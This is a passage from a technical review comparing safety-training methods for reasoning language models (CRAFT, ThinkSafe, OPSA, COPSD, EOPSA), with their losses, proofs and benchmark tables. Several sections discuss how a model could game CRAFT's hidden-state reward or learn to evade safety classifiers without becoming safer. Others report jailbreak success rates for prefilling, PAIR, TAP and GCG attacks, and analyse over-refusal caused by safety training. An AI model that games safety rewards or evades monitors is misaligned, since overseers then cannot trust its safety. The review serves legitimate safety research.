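Removing the consistency reward nearly quadrupled mean harm, raising it by 27.2 points, which Luo and colleagues report as 27.2%. Surprisingly, answers were safer without the text reward than without either of the other two. This may be because the latent reward raises p and the consistency reward then favours answers with a similarly high P.

The hidden-state rewards clearly helped in this experiment, but the text-only version is a weak comparison. Its answer harm stayed at 26 to 31 points, whereas plain GRPO with one safety score made nearly all answers safe in Sun and colleagues' experiments on other models and prompts. Luo and colleagues also didn't test a judge that reads the reasoning trace. SARA's results suggest that such a judge can reduce unsafe reasoning without access to hidden states, so CRAFT's gain may come from scoring the reasoning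 rather than from using hidden states to score it.

### The claim that CRAFT rules out superficial alignment

In their conference slides, Luo and colleagues describe superficial safety alignment as "provably sub-optimal" under CRAFT. They base this on the proposition that, at a local optimum of the total reward, the average gap between p and P is at most C × ε, where ε is the size of a small change to the hidden state and C is a constant that depends on the two small networks.

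The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the gap is larger than that. Shift the hidden state slightly so that p moves towards P, and leave the model's outputs unchanged. The text reward stays the same and the consistency reward rises. The total reward therefore rises, so the model was not at a local optimum after all. The argument relies on four assumptions:

- **A small change in the hidden state causes only a small change in p.** This is reasonable for ordinary networks with fixed parameters. But it only limits how far p can move, while the proof needs p to move by a useful amount in the right direction. In a region where the safety head's output is flat, p may hardly move at all.
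- **The hidden state can shift while the model's outputs keep exactly the same probabilities.** This may be nearly true of a large model, but exact equality is doubtful, because the answer depends partly on the state at the end of the reasoning.
- **GRPO reaches a local optimum of the total reward.** Real training runs stop when the budget runs out, and Luo and colleagues say that longer training would improve their results.
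- **The judge of the answer stays fixed during training.** This is the easiest assumption to satisfy, because developers can freeze the judge.

The proof also requires that the latent reward fall by no more than the consistency reward rises. Luo and colleagues show that the latent reward changes only slightly, but the consistency reward also rises only slightly, so the fall could still be larger than the rise.

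The larger problem is that the proposition concerns p, the safety head's estimate, and not the text of the trace. For SARA, Zhou and colleagues had judges read that text. If the safety head gives a high score to a harmful trace, p and P are close and the proposition is satisfied, even though the trace contains the same dangerous instructions. The mismatch remained after training, with the Qwen model still scoring 16.5 for trace harm and 5.6 for answer harm on JailbreakBench.

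### Whether hidden states can shift on their own

In the proof, the improved model writes the same outputs as before and gets a higher reward only because its hidden state has changed. If those outputs include the reasoning trace, the harmful reasoning is still there. The proof therefore describes a way for a model to earn the consistency reward without becoming safer.

GRPO is unlikely to find this route directly. When a reward depends on hidden states, a small change to the model's parameters affects the expected reward in two ways:

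change in expected reward = effect of making some responses more likely + effect of changing the hidden states for the same responses

Standard GRPO treats each reward as a fixed number, so it follows only the first effect. It gets no training signal from a shift that leaves every output probability unchanged. This makes the feared shortcut less likely, but it also undermines the third assumption, because GRPO can stop at a point where the improvement used in the proof is still possible.

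Wang and colleagues train hidden states directly by adding a loss that pulls together the states that correct solutions reach just before the answer. This raised average accuracy in mathematics by 3.8 to 6.2 points over DAPO. A similar loss based on CRAFT's safety score could move the hidden states without the text becoming safer.

CRAFT's model can still learn to write text that produces a hidden state that earns a high reward. Since the reward uses only the last reasoning token's state, ending the trace with a stock sentence about safety might be enough. Other updates can also shift the states, which would make the safety head less accurate because it was trained on the model's states before reinforcement learning. After training a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, Luo and colleagues found that the hidden states of safe and unsafe traces were farther apart, and those of rethink traces had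 moved slightly towards the safe group. This is consistent with safer reasoning, but the states could also have changed without the reasoning becoming safer. The fall in trace harm is more convincing because GPT-4o judged the text without access to the states.

One way to prevent drift is to take the hidden states from a frozen copy of the model. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, used this method to reduce false statements by a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. The model in training wrote corrections to doubtful claims, the frozen copy processed the text, and small classifiers scored the copy's hidden states. The model in training could therefore raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its own hidden states.

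The whole system, in which the classifiers also flagged doubtful claims and chose the best of 32 corrections, produced 58% fewer false statements. Changes in what the model wrote unaided accounted for only 10 percentage points of that reduction. After training, the classifiers selected corrections equally well using the trained model's states or the frozen copy's, so there was no sign that training had disrupted them. Prasad and colleagues caution that further training might still teach a model to evade the classifiers.

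## ThinkSafe and OPSA: learning from a copy of the model that was told to be safe

When a frozen copy of a model is told that a request is harmful, it often refuses requests it would otherwise have complied with. ThinkSafe has the copy write complete refusals, which the model then learns to imitate. OPSA has the model write its own response and uses the copy's predictions to correct it token by token. In both methods, the copy's extra information comes from a short instruction and a label that marks each prompt as harmful or harmless.

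### How ThinkSafe makes its training data

ThinkSafe takes its prompts from SafeChain, a public safety dataset. It prefixes each harmful prompt with an instruction such as "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The frozen copy then writes a reasoning trace and a refusal. The copy responds to harmless prompts without an added instruction. Llama Guard accepts or rejects each response as a whole.

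The model in training sees only the original prompt and learns to reproduce the accepted response. The loss is

loss = −( log p(first token) + log p(second token) + … + log p(last token) )

where each p is the probability that the model gives to that token after the prompt and the earlier tokens. Every token counts equally, so the sentence that recognises the danger has no more weight than the filler around it.

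The guard rejects few refusals, from 0.2% of those by the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 13% of those by the smallest R1 derivative, so the training refusals are safe mostly because of the instruction. *ThinkSafe* also tested filtering without the instruction, sampling five ordinary responses per prompt and keeping the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time has only a 3% chance of being kept, so this filter removes most of the prompts on which the model needs training. On Qwen3-8B, the safety average (lower is better) was 19.6 before training, 21.3 after training with this filter and 4.5 after training with ThinkSafe.

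ThinkSafe had the best safety average on six of seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. On Qwen3-4B, harmful responses to HarmBench fell from 38% to 10%, and average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. Two larger Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also became much safer with almost no change in accuracy. The R1 derivatives improved less. The smallest still gave harmful responses to 74% of StrongREJECT prompts, down from 82% before training.

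The reasoning in the refusals matters too. Removing it from the training data worsened the safety average of the 8-billion-parameter R1 derivative from 19.1 to 33.7 and lowered its reasoning accuracy by more than three points. The smallest Qwen3 model became slightly safer without it but also lost accuracy.

### The closest safe distribution

ThinkSafe's theory explains why a model's own refusals might do less damage than someone else's. Suppose a model has three possible responses to a harmful prompt: one refusal with probability 0.1, another with probability 0.3, and a harmful answer with probability 0.6. Safety training has to move all the probability to the two refusals. Keeping their proportions gives 0.25 and 0.75, and the KL divergence from the original model is then 0.92. Splitting the probability evenly gives 1.06. In general,

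KL(target‖original) = −log(share of the original's responses that the guard accepts) + KL(target‖original's accepted responses)

The logarithm is the same for every target, and the last term is zero only when the target is the original model's distribution with the rejected responses removed and the rest rescaled. This target is therefore the closest distribution to the original whose responses the guard would all accept.

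ThinkSafe's training data follows this distribution exactly for harmless prompts. For harmful ones, the instruction may favour some refusals over others and so move the target further from the original model. ThinkSafe proves that its target is still closer to the original model than an outside teacher's if the teacher's extra divergence, averaged over all prompts, is larger than the extra divergence caused by the instruction. This condition does not depend on the teacher's size, so a teacher as small as the student can still be a poor match. Training Qwen3-1.7B on data from an R1 derivative of similar size lowered its reasoning accuracy by 22.6 percentage points.

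ThinkSafe reports perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, instead of measuring the divergences in the condition. For Qwen3-1.7B, ThinkSafe's refusals had a perplexity of 1.55, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1, a dataset written by a larger model. Repetitive text also has low perplexity, so this only partly supports the theory. Staying close to the original model also doesn't guarantee better reasoning. On Qwen3-8B, three methods that imitate outside teachers were slightly more accurate than ThinkSafe.

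### On-policy self-distillation

ThinkSafe trains on responses that start well, so its dataset of clean refusals contains few examples of a model recovering from a bad start. In use, however, a model continues its own text, which may go wrong within a few tokens. On-policy self-distillation addresses this by training the model on responses it has just written.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, developed this version of the method for mathematics. The student is the model in training, and the teacher is a frozen copy. Each training step has three parts:

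1. The student writes a response to a problem.
2. The teacher receives the problem, a worked solution and the student's response. It writes nothing, but at every position in the response it calculates the probabilities of the next token.
3. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Only the teacher sees the worked solution, which is the privileged context. Training needs only one response per problem, so there is no group of responses whose scores could all be equal. On three mathematics competitions, Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 43.4% at its best checkpoint, while GRPO's best was 37.7%. On the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the lead over GRPO was less than one point.

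Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, adapted the method to safety and called it OPSA. There is no worked solution for a harmful request, so the teacher gets an instruction instead. For a harmful prompt, the instruction says that the only allowed action is to refuse. For a harmless prompt, it tells the teacher to be helpful and not to refuse or add disclaimers. The loss for one response is

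loss = sum over positions t of KL( teacher's probabilities at t ‖ student's probabilities at t )

Both sets of probabilities depend on the prompt and the student's text so far, but only the teacher's depend on the instruction. The formula puts the teacher's distribution first, but in their main runs Fu and colleagues averaged the divergences in both directions.

Suppose that at one position there are only two possible tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins to comply. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is

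0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.8) = 1.354 − 0.208 ≈ 1.15 nats

A nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms. If the student also gave 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence would be 0 and the token would produce no update.

A language model calculates a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. With this loss, the update changes each score in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's, which in this example is +0.7 for refusing and −0.7 for complying. The change is the same whichever token the student chose, so the update moves the student toward refusing even if it has never sampled a refusal. GRPO can only reinforce a refusal that appears in the group.

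### What happened to the final reward

OPSA replaces the final reward instead of dividing it among the tokens, and no judge reads the finished response during training. Its divergences measure only how much the instruction changes the teacher's predictions. Unlike the changes in value in the earlier step-level example, they don't add up to the change in a judge's expected verdict.

The loss resembles the KL penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that OPSA pulls the model towards a copy of the original model that has been instructed to be safe. The instruction makes the signal more relevant to safety, but the loss can still penalize harmless differences in wording. Zhao and colleagues found that stylistic words, such as those connecting one reasoning step to the next, often had larger divergences than mathematical words. They capped the contribution of each possible token, which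 prevented accuracy from declining during training.

OPSA also has no equivalent of ThinkSafe's guard. If the teacher would comply despite its instruction, the student gets no training signal towards refusing. If the instruction is wrong, for example because someone labelled a harmless prompt as harmful, the student learns to refuse that kind of prompt. *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026) raises this concern about requests whose danger depends on an image, where the privileged context is an interpretation of the evidence and could be mistaken. The student could then learn a wrong boundary between safe and unsafe requests, which is worse than a few noisy labels.

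### Where the teacher and student disagree

Fu and colleagues measured the divergence along 500 responses that the original Qwen3-0.6B wrote to harmful prompts, half of them disguised. It was highest in the first 10 tokens and had mostly disappeared by the 30th. Some tokens also had large divergences even allowing for their position, including openings such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and formatting such as the asterisks for bold text.

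This is evidence that OPSA's signal is localized as well as dense, since most of it falls where the model begins to comply. However, the evidence comes from the smallest of the five models. Low divergence later in the response also doesn't prove that the later text is harmless, because after a long passage of compliance the teacher may predict further compliance. *EOPSA* (2026) treats this collapse of the teacher's signal as a major limit of the method.

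After ThinkSafe training, the student still differed from the teacher at many positions, including the early ones. OPSA reduced this divergence more, as expected, because it trains the model to reduce it and ThinkSafe does not. Comparing how safely the resulting models behave is a better test of the two methods.

### OPSA compared with ThinkSafe

Fu and colleagues trained five models with each method, using the same 40,000 prompts. Each cell below gives percentages for the original model, ThinkSafe and OPSA. Harm is the mean of HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. Over-refusal is the mean of XSTest and WildBenign, the harmless part of WildJailbreak. Reasoning covers mathematics, science and programming.

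| Model | Harmful responses, mean of three tests | Over-refusal, mean of two tests | Reasoning accuracy, mean of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 / 19.0 / 15.4 | 1.7 / 14.8 / 6.4 | 51.7 / 44.3 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 / 13.8 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 4.6 / 11.9 | 71.4 / 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 / 1.1 / 1.9 | 0.8 / 8.1 / 6.2 | 84.0 / 83.3 / 86.6 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 73.3 / 42.0 / 32.3 | 0.7 / 13.9 / 6.3 | 61.2 / 57.6 / 60.9 |
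| R1-Llama-8B | 54.8 / 10.0 / 8.8 | 0.3 / 8.0 / 4.1 | 73.0 / 71.1 / 71.8 |

Fu and colleagues combine the five harm and over-refusal rates into a safety score, which is 100 minus their mean. For every model, OPSA beat ThinkSafe on both this score (by 4.00 points on average) and reasoning accuracy (by 3.04 points on average). Compared with the original models, ThinkSafe lost about 3.5 points of accuracy on average and OPSA lost about 0.4, so OPSA nearly eliminated the safety tax in this experiment. More than half of OPSA's reasoning advantage over ThinkSafe came from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

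On Qwen3-1.7B, the combined score hides OPSA's excessive refusal of harmless requests. OPSA cut harmful responses by ten points more than ThinkSafe did, but the trained model refused 21% of the harmless requests in WildBenign, compared with 8% for ThinkSafe and none for the original model.

On the two smallest models, OPSA had the better safety score with any amount of data from a tenth of the prompts to all of them.

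Results against attacks, measured by the percentage of attempts that succeeded, were more mixed. A prefilling attack forces the model's reasoning to begin with a promise to help. OPSA's signal is strongest at the start of the reasoning, and OPSA resisted these attacks better than ThinkSafe on all five models. No prefilling attack succeeded against the OPSA-trained versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Under the PAIR attack, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models.

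| Model | Prefilling, ThinkSafe | Prefilling, OPSA | PAIR, ThinkSafe | PAIR, OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.7 | 2.3 | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.8 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 8.6 | 12.8 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 14.3 | 3.6 | 34.8 | 25.8 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 8.2 | 0.4 | 18.0 | 20.5 |

One possible reason is that PAIR changes the request until it no longer looks harmful, so learning to refuse at the first sign of danger helps less. In these attack tests, the judge read only the final answer, not the reasoning.

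### How much of the gain comes from the model's own text

Fu and colleagues attribute OPSA's advantage over ThinkSafe to training on the model's own responses, but the two methods also differ in other ways. OPSA's teacher is told to be helpful on harmless prompts and ThinkSafe's copy is not, which could partly explain why OPSA over-refuses less. OPSA also trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, while ThinkSafe only raises the probability of the tokens that the copy wrote.

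An experiment in *ThinkSafe* suggests that matching probabilities may matter a good deal. The paper tests its own version of on-policy self-distillation on Qwen3-0.6B, with the short refusal instruction for harmful prompts and no instruction for harmless ones. It also tests a version of ThinkSafe that keeps the written refusals but, on harmless prompts, matches the original model's full probabilities along text the original model wrote.

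| Method, Qwen3-0.6B | Safety average (lower is better) | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 |
| ThinkSafe with matched probabilities | 26.4 | 45.5 |

On-policy self-distillation was only slightly better than plain ThinkSafe, which took a small fraction of the training time. ThinkSafe with matched probabilities was the safest of the four, though it didn't train on the student's own text. These results come from one small model, and a stronger instruction might have helped the on-policy version. Still, they make it unclear how much of OPSA's gain depends on fresh responses.

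The size of the safety tax also depends on how much of the model changes. ThinkSafe used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on GSM8K then fell only from 72.5% to 72.4%. Fu and colleagues updated all the parameters in their reproduction of ThinkSafe, and the same model fell from 79.1% to 69.8%. Full training also made it much safer, with 8% harmful responses on HarmBench instead of 40%. Some of the tax that OPSA avoids may therefore come from full-parameter training, but Fu and colleagues did not test OPSA with LoRA.

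### Choosing the teacher's instruction

OPSA can only teach what the instruction brings out, so Fu and colleagues needed a way to compare instructions before training. Their measure is the teacher flip rate:

teacher flip rate = share of harmful prompts on which the frozen model is unsafe without the instruction and safe with it

If a model responds unsafely to 80 of 100 harmful prompts, and the instruction makes 60 of those responses safe, the flip rate is 60%. The flip rate can't exceed the model's original rate of unsafe responses, so it is useful for comparing instructions on one model but not for comparing models.

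GPT-5.5 wrote 30 candidate instructions that varied in features such as strictness, length and type of refusal. Fu and colleagues chose three with low, medium and high flip rates and trained three small models with each. The weakest was "As a responsible model, never comply with harmful prompts; refuse silently." The strongest, which they used in the main experiments, also rules out safer versions of the request, academic discussion and partial help. Each cell below gives percentages for the weakest, middle and strongest instruction.

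| Model | Teacher flip rate | Harmful responses after training, HarmBench | Refusals of harmless prompts after training, WildBenign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11 / 71 / 78 | 73.0 / 11.4 / 5.1 | 0.3 / 24.8 / 23.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19 / 58 / 66 | 41.9 / 15.9 / 9.3 | 0.0 / 8.8 / 19.0 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 9 / 35 / 54 | 75.8 / 40.1 / 34.7 | 4.1 / 16.6 / 16.5 |

Within each model, instructions with higher flip rates were followed by less harm after training. Fu and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation of −1, but each correlation is based on only three instructions, which would fall into perfect reverse order by chance one time in six. Finding the same order on three models is more convincing, though these are not independent tests because the models shared the same instructions. The experiment shows that a strict, specific instruction works much better than a vague one, but it is weak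 evidence that flip rate can be used to pick the best of several strict instructions.

Over-refusal rose with the flip rate in Fu and colleagues' own figures, although they say it did not. On all three models, both stronger instructions led to far more refusals of harmless WildBenign prompts than the weakest one. Flip rate measures how often an instruction prevents an unsafe response, but not whether it makes the teacher too cautious. Measuring how often the same instruction makes the teacher refuse harmless requests would be a useful second check.

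The flip rate comes from HarmBench, which is also one of the final tests, so the choice of instruction could favour that test. The main results also use the checkpoint with the best safety score on the test sets. This applies to both OPSA and ThinkSafe, so it should affect their absolute scores more than the comparison between them.

### When the teacher is too cautious

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, found a more serious form of over-caution in models that read images and text. Their teacher gets a constitution, a written policy that defines harm and explains how to respond to requests with different levels of risk. Plain self-distillation from this teacher raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model's safety on VLSBench, a set of dangerous image-text requests, from 69% to 99%. But the trained model's answers became short and formulaic,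 and on another test, BeaverTails-V, it won only 25% of helpfulness comparisons with the original model (50% would be a tie).

The answers shared few words with the constitution, so the student was not copying it. The teacher's own answers became short and cautious when it was given the constitution, and the student learned that style along with the policy. Wen and colleagues argue that the direction of their KL divergence made this worse. They put the student first, which heavily penalises any token to which the teacher assigns very low probability, including tokens that begin a longer explanation. The direction can't fully explain the over-caution, because when Fu and colleagues tried both directions on Qwen3-0.6B, putting the student first led to less over-refusal (8.5%) than putting the teacher first (10.3%).

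Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation, or COPSD, retrains the teacher before using it. The teacher learns from two kinds of example, both with the constitution in the prompt. One pairs ordinary requests with the original model's own answers, which preserves its style. The other uses safe answers from stronger models. The original model rewrote these answers, and Wen and colleagues sampled them to match its usual length. Distillation then proceeds as before. On BeaverTails-V, the resulting model beat the original 78% of the time on safety and 81% on helpfulness, compared with 64% and 51% for GRPO. Some of this advantage may come from the stronger models' answers, which GRPO did not have. GRPO was safer on several other tests, although on one of them, VLGuard, it complied with only 52% of safe requests, compared with 95% for COPSD.

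A hybrid version brings the final reward back:

token advantage = A × (1 + λ × sign of A × d)

Here A is the advantage of the whole response, λ is a setting, and d is a normalised measure of how much more likely the token is under the teacher than under the student. If A is −1 and λ is 0.5, a token that is much less likely under the teacher (d = −1) gets −1.5, while one that is much more likely (d = +1) gets −0.5. The final reward determines whether the response is reinforced, and the teacher's probabilities help determine which tokens get most of the credit or blame. This comes closer to credit assignment than OPSA does. The hybrid was safer than standard COPSD on most tests of the Qwen3-VL model, but less safe on most tests of the other two.

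### How self-distillation can harm reasoning

A teacher that already has the answer can also be bad at showing a student how to find it. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied this in mathematics. When the 7-billion-parameter R1 derivative worked alone on 100 difficult problems, its responses averaged about 13,000 tokens and contained 183 expressions of uncertainty, such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe". With the full solution in its prompt, it used 1,900 tokens and nine such expressions.

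A student that learns from such a teacher picks up its confidence without having the solution. After on-policy self-distillation with full solutions, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, whereas GRPO raised it slightly. Giving the teacher only the final part of each solution, without the reasoning trace, made the drop smaller but did not eliminate it.

Kim and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment to separate the style of the reasoning from its correctness. They trained the model to imitate 800 correct responses, written either with or without the solution in the prompt. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 55% before training, 51% after imitating the responses written without the solution, and 20% after imitating those written with it. They also ran GRPO with a negative advantage for each occurrence of any of ten uncertainty words. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though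 less than with self-distillation. This supports their explanation, but penalising common words could disrupt reasoning in other ways.

The damage depended on how varied the problems were. In chemistry, where the training and test questions covered the same six main types, self-distillation produced shorter and more accurate responses than GRPO. On a broad set of mathematics problems, it did worse than GRPO. Updating the teacher along with the student increased the damage, because the student's growing confidence carried over to the teacher, which then made the student even more confident. OPSA avoids this loop by keeping its teacher frozen.

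These findings seem to conflict with the gains that Zhao and colleagues reported in mathematics. Their recipe differs in that it trains on only the first 1,024 tokens of each response, caps the influence of stylistic tokens, and tells the teacher to solve the problem in its own way after reading the solution. Any of these differences could protect the student's habit of checking its work.

OPSA's teacher isn't given solutions to mathematics problems, which may be why most of the models trained with OPSA kept their reasoning ability. The exception is Qwen3-0.6B, whose accuracy on MATH500 fell from 76% to 64%. But the teacher does have privileged information about safety, because its instruction includes whether the request is harmful, which the student has to work out from the prompt. If the student learns to refuse with the teacher's certainty, it may stop weighing ambiguous requests, and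 the refusals of harmless WildBenign prompts are consistent with this. Fu and colleagues did not measure expressions of uncertainty, so it is unclear whether OPSA suppresses them as self-distillation did in mathematics.

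## EOPSA and SafeSteer: training on a small set of tokens

OPSA compares the student with its teacher at every token, although most of the divergence falls on a few of them. Two related methods, EOPSA and SafeSteer, compare less. EOPSA uses only certain positions in each response, on average between four and seven for the three models in its main comparison. SafeSteer uses every position but compares the probabilities of only 50 vocabulary items, many of them words that models use when they refuse. Both aim to make a model safer without changing the rest of its behaviour.

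### When the teacher can't rescue a response

Early in training, a student's response to a harmful prompt may be unsafe from the first sentence. The teacher then has to make its predictions after that unsafe text, which weakens the effect of its instruction to refuse. *EOPSA* measures this with the teacher rescue rate:

rescue rate at length t = share of responses that are safe when the student writes the first t tokens and the teacher writes the rest

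The rescue rate is the fraction of responses to harmful prompts that are safe when the student starts them and the teacher finishes them. For example, if the student writes the first 128 tokens of 100 responses and 80 are safe once the teacher finishes them, the rescue rate at 128 tokens is 0.80. The rate falls steeply as the student writes more before the teacher takes over. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) describes a similar decay in on-policy distillation more generally.

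EOPSA therefore limits how much the student writes during training. Every 50 steps, it measures the rescue rate at 128, 256 and 1,024 tokens, and sets the limit to the longest of these at which the rate is at least 0.75, or to 128 if none qualifies. If the rates were 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50, the limit would be 128 tokens, and if they later rose to 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, it would be 1,024. In the Qwen3-1.7B run that the EOPSA paper describes in detail, the limit went straight from 128 to 1,024 at step 50, so the adaptive schedule changed it only once.

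The team doesn't keep the limit short throughout because, when the teacher writes the opening and the student finishes, the student is more likely to stay safe after a longer opening. This shows that a model tends to continue as it began, as Peng and colleagues also found, but it is only indirect evidence that longer training responses are better.

The rescue rate is also hard to interpret. The judge scores the student's text together with the teacher's continuation, so a teacher that refuses after 500 harmful tokens may still count as having failed. Because the teacher is frozen, any rise in the rate during training must come from the student writing safer openings. Late in training, the rate therefore depends heavily on how safe the student already is.

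### Six classes of tokens

The team also found that, in responses from the untrained student, about 8% of positions accounted for 80% of the divergence. They sorted these positions into six classes by comparing the student's most likely token with the teacher's.

| Class | The two top tokens | Example, student → teacher | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot | Only the teacher's signals a turn away from the task | "The" → "But" | Yes |
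| Intent | The student's continues the task and the teacher's starts to examine it | "make" → "check" | Yes |
| Risk | At least one is a word about harm or refusal | "user" → "safety" | Yes |
| Function | Both are punctuation or grammatical words | "on" → "or" | No |
| Consistent | They are the same, but with different probabilities | "want" → "want" | No |
| Other | Any other pair | "approach" → "handle" | No |

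Pivot, Intent and Risk made up 29% of the high-divergence positions and 48% of the divergence at those positions. The team attributes the rest to stylistic differences unrelated to safety. This explanation doesn't fit the Consistent class very well, because there both models rank the same word first and differ only in confidence.

In practice, the classifier is a set of word lists. Before training, a language model such as GPT-4o sorts token pairs from a separate set of harmful prompts and compiles lists for each model family. During training, a program looks up each pair in these lists. To check the program, three annotators labelled 600 pairs without seeing its decisions. For 95% of the pairs, the program agreed with the majority of annotators on whether the pair was safety-relevant. This confirms that the lists match the definitions of the classes, but not that the definitions pick out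 the positions that make a model safer.

The loss for one response is

loss = (1 ÷ N) × sum over kept positions of KL( teacher's probabilities ‖ student's probabilities )

where N is the number of kept positions within the length limit. If there are none, the loss is zero. Dividing by N gives every response with at least one kept position a similar weight. Each position in a response with two of them therefore counts ten times as much as each position in a response with 20.

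The top two tokens only determine whether the loss includes a position. At each included position, the loss compares the probabilities of 512 tokens, so the student learns about many tokens besides those two.

In one example, the prompt asks for a fictional plot that attacks the identities of transgender people. EOPSA keeps 8 of the first 128 positions. At one of them, the student's top token is "user" and the teacher's is "safety", with a divergence of 11.25. At another, the student's is "Then" and the teacher's is "But", a turn towards refusal, with a divergence of only 1.19. EOPSA drops the position where the top tokens are "approach" and "handle", although the divergence there is 3.94. Ranking positions by divergence alone would have placed it above the one with "Then" and "But".

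The filter doesn't remove all of the teacher's style. The teacher is instructed to identify the request's "core intent and safety risks" and to conclude that it must refuse. The words "intent", "safety", "risk" and "refuse" are also on the lists for the Qwen models, so EOPSA trains on some of the positions where the teacher repeats its instruction. In a published example, the trained 1.7-billion-parameter model's reasoning mentions the "core intent" of a request and its "safety risks". To address the same problem, Wen and colleagues retrained the teacher so that its style stayed closer to the original model's.

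### EOPSA's results

The team trained each model for 200 steps, with 32 responses per step. Each cell below gives three percentages. The first is the share of safe responses to harmful prompts, averaged over HarmBench, WildChat, WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT. The second is over-refusal, averaged over XSTest and OKTest, another set of harmless questions. The third is accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science and programming.

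| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | R1-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4 / 0.2 / 62.8 | 71.4 / 1.2 / 74.7 | 45.2 / 1.4 / 66.7 |
| GRPO | 83.7 / 13.4 / 60.0 | 95.1 / 7.4 / 71.9 | 85.4 / 8.2 / 65.7 |
| ThinkSafe | 79.5 / 2.6 / 60.3 | 93.0 / 2.8 / 74.1 | 70.4 / 4.2 / 64.8 |
| Plain self-distillation | 83.5 / 6.8 / 60.5 | 94.2 / 4.0 / 73.9 | 75.6 / 5.4 / 66.1 |
| OPSA | 88.7 / 10.6 / 59.9 | 96.7 / 6.4 / 73.6 | 93.4 / 12.6 / 65.7 |
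| EOPSA | 91.1 / 6.2 / 61.7 | 98.1 / 6.2 / 74.3 | 96.1 / 14.6 / 66.7 |

EOPSA had the best average safety on all three models. The fairest comparison is with plain self-distillation, which used the same data, teacher and number of steps but trained on every position. EOPSA was safer by 7.7, 3.9 and 20.5 points, and its reasoning accuracy was higher by 0.4 to 1.2 points.

The large gain on the R1 derivative came with much more over-refusal. The model refused 14.6% of harmless questions after EOPSA, compared with 5.4% after plain self-distillation. On XSTest alone, the rate was 14.4%, twice OPSA's 7.2%.

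The comparison with OPSA is less direct because the team ran OPSA with its official code and settings. EOPSA's safety lead was 1.4 to 2.7 points. On the R1 derivative, the lead came almost entirely from StrongREJECT, where 98.1% of responses were safe with EOPSA and 85.3% with OPSA. OPSA did slightly better on WildChat and WildJailbreak.

EOPSA also worked on larger models. Average safety rose from 79.6% to 99.2% on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 74.0% to 99.7% on the 32-billion-parameter one, while reasoning accuracy fell by about half a point or less. Over-refusal rose from about 1.5% to 6.6% and 7.4%, respectively. The team did not train these models with any other method, so it is unclear whether EOPSA keeps its advantage over other methods at these sizes.

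Three automated attacks on Qwen3-4B had mixed results. TAP works like PAIR but explores several rewritten requests at once and drops the unpromising ones. The table gives the percentage of 100 attempts that succeeded.

| Method | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28 | 26 | 21 |
| ThinkSafe | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| OPSA | 2 | 4 | 37 |
| EOPSA | 0 | 0 | 17 |

The team designed its version of GCG to make the model skip its reasoning and start complying at once. Training with OPSA made the model more vulnerable to this attack. Training with EOPSA did not, but ThinkSafe, which trains the model to imitate complete refusals, protected it better than either method.

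### GRPO against plain self-distillation

In EOPSA's results, plain self-distillation, which gives hundreds of separate values per response, did not make any of the three models safer than GRPO, which gives one score per response. Average safety was 83.66% with GRPO against 83.48% with self-distillation on Qwen3-1.7B, 95.13% against 94.18% on Qwen3-4B, and 85.42% against 75.63% on the R1 derivative. These results for plain self-distillation don't support the usual argument for token-level feedback, which is that a single score is too coarse for safety training.

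GRPO had an advantage on the safety benchmarks because Llama Guard both graded them and supplied GRPO's training reward for harmful prompts. GRPO also refused more harmless questions than plain self-distillation on every model, with rates of 13.4% against 6.8%, 7.4% against 4.0%, and 8.2% against 5.4%. Some of its safety score may come from this broader tendency to refuse. Its reasoning accuracy was also lower than plain self-distillation's on every model, by 0.3 to 2.0 points.

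In other ways, the setup may have held GRPO back. Both GRPO and self-distillation used 32 responses per step, but GRPO's were four responses to each of eight prompts, so it covered a quarter as many prompts. Groups of four also often give no training signal. The experiment doesn't show which method would do better with a different judge or larger groups. The one consistent benefit of plain self-distillation across all three comparisons is less collateral damage. The safety advantage over GRPO appears only after EOPSA selects which positions to train.

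### Which positions mattered

The team tested the parts of EOPSA on Qwen3-1.7B, whose average safety before training was 54.4%. The table combines several of these experiments.

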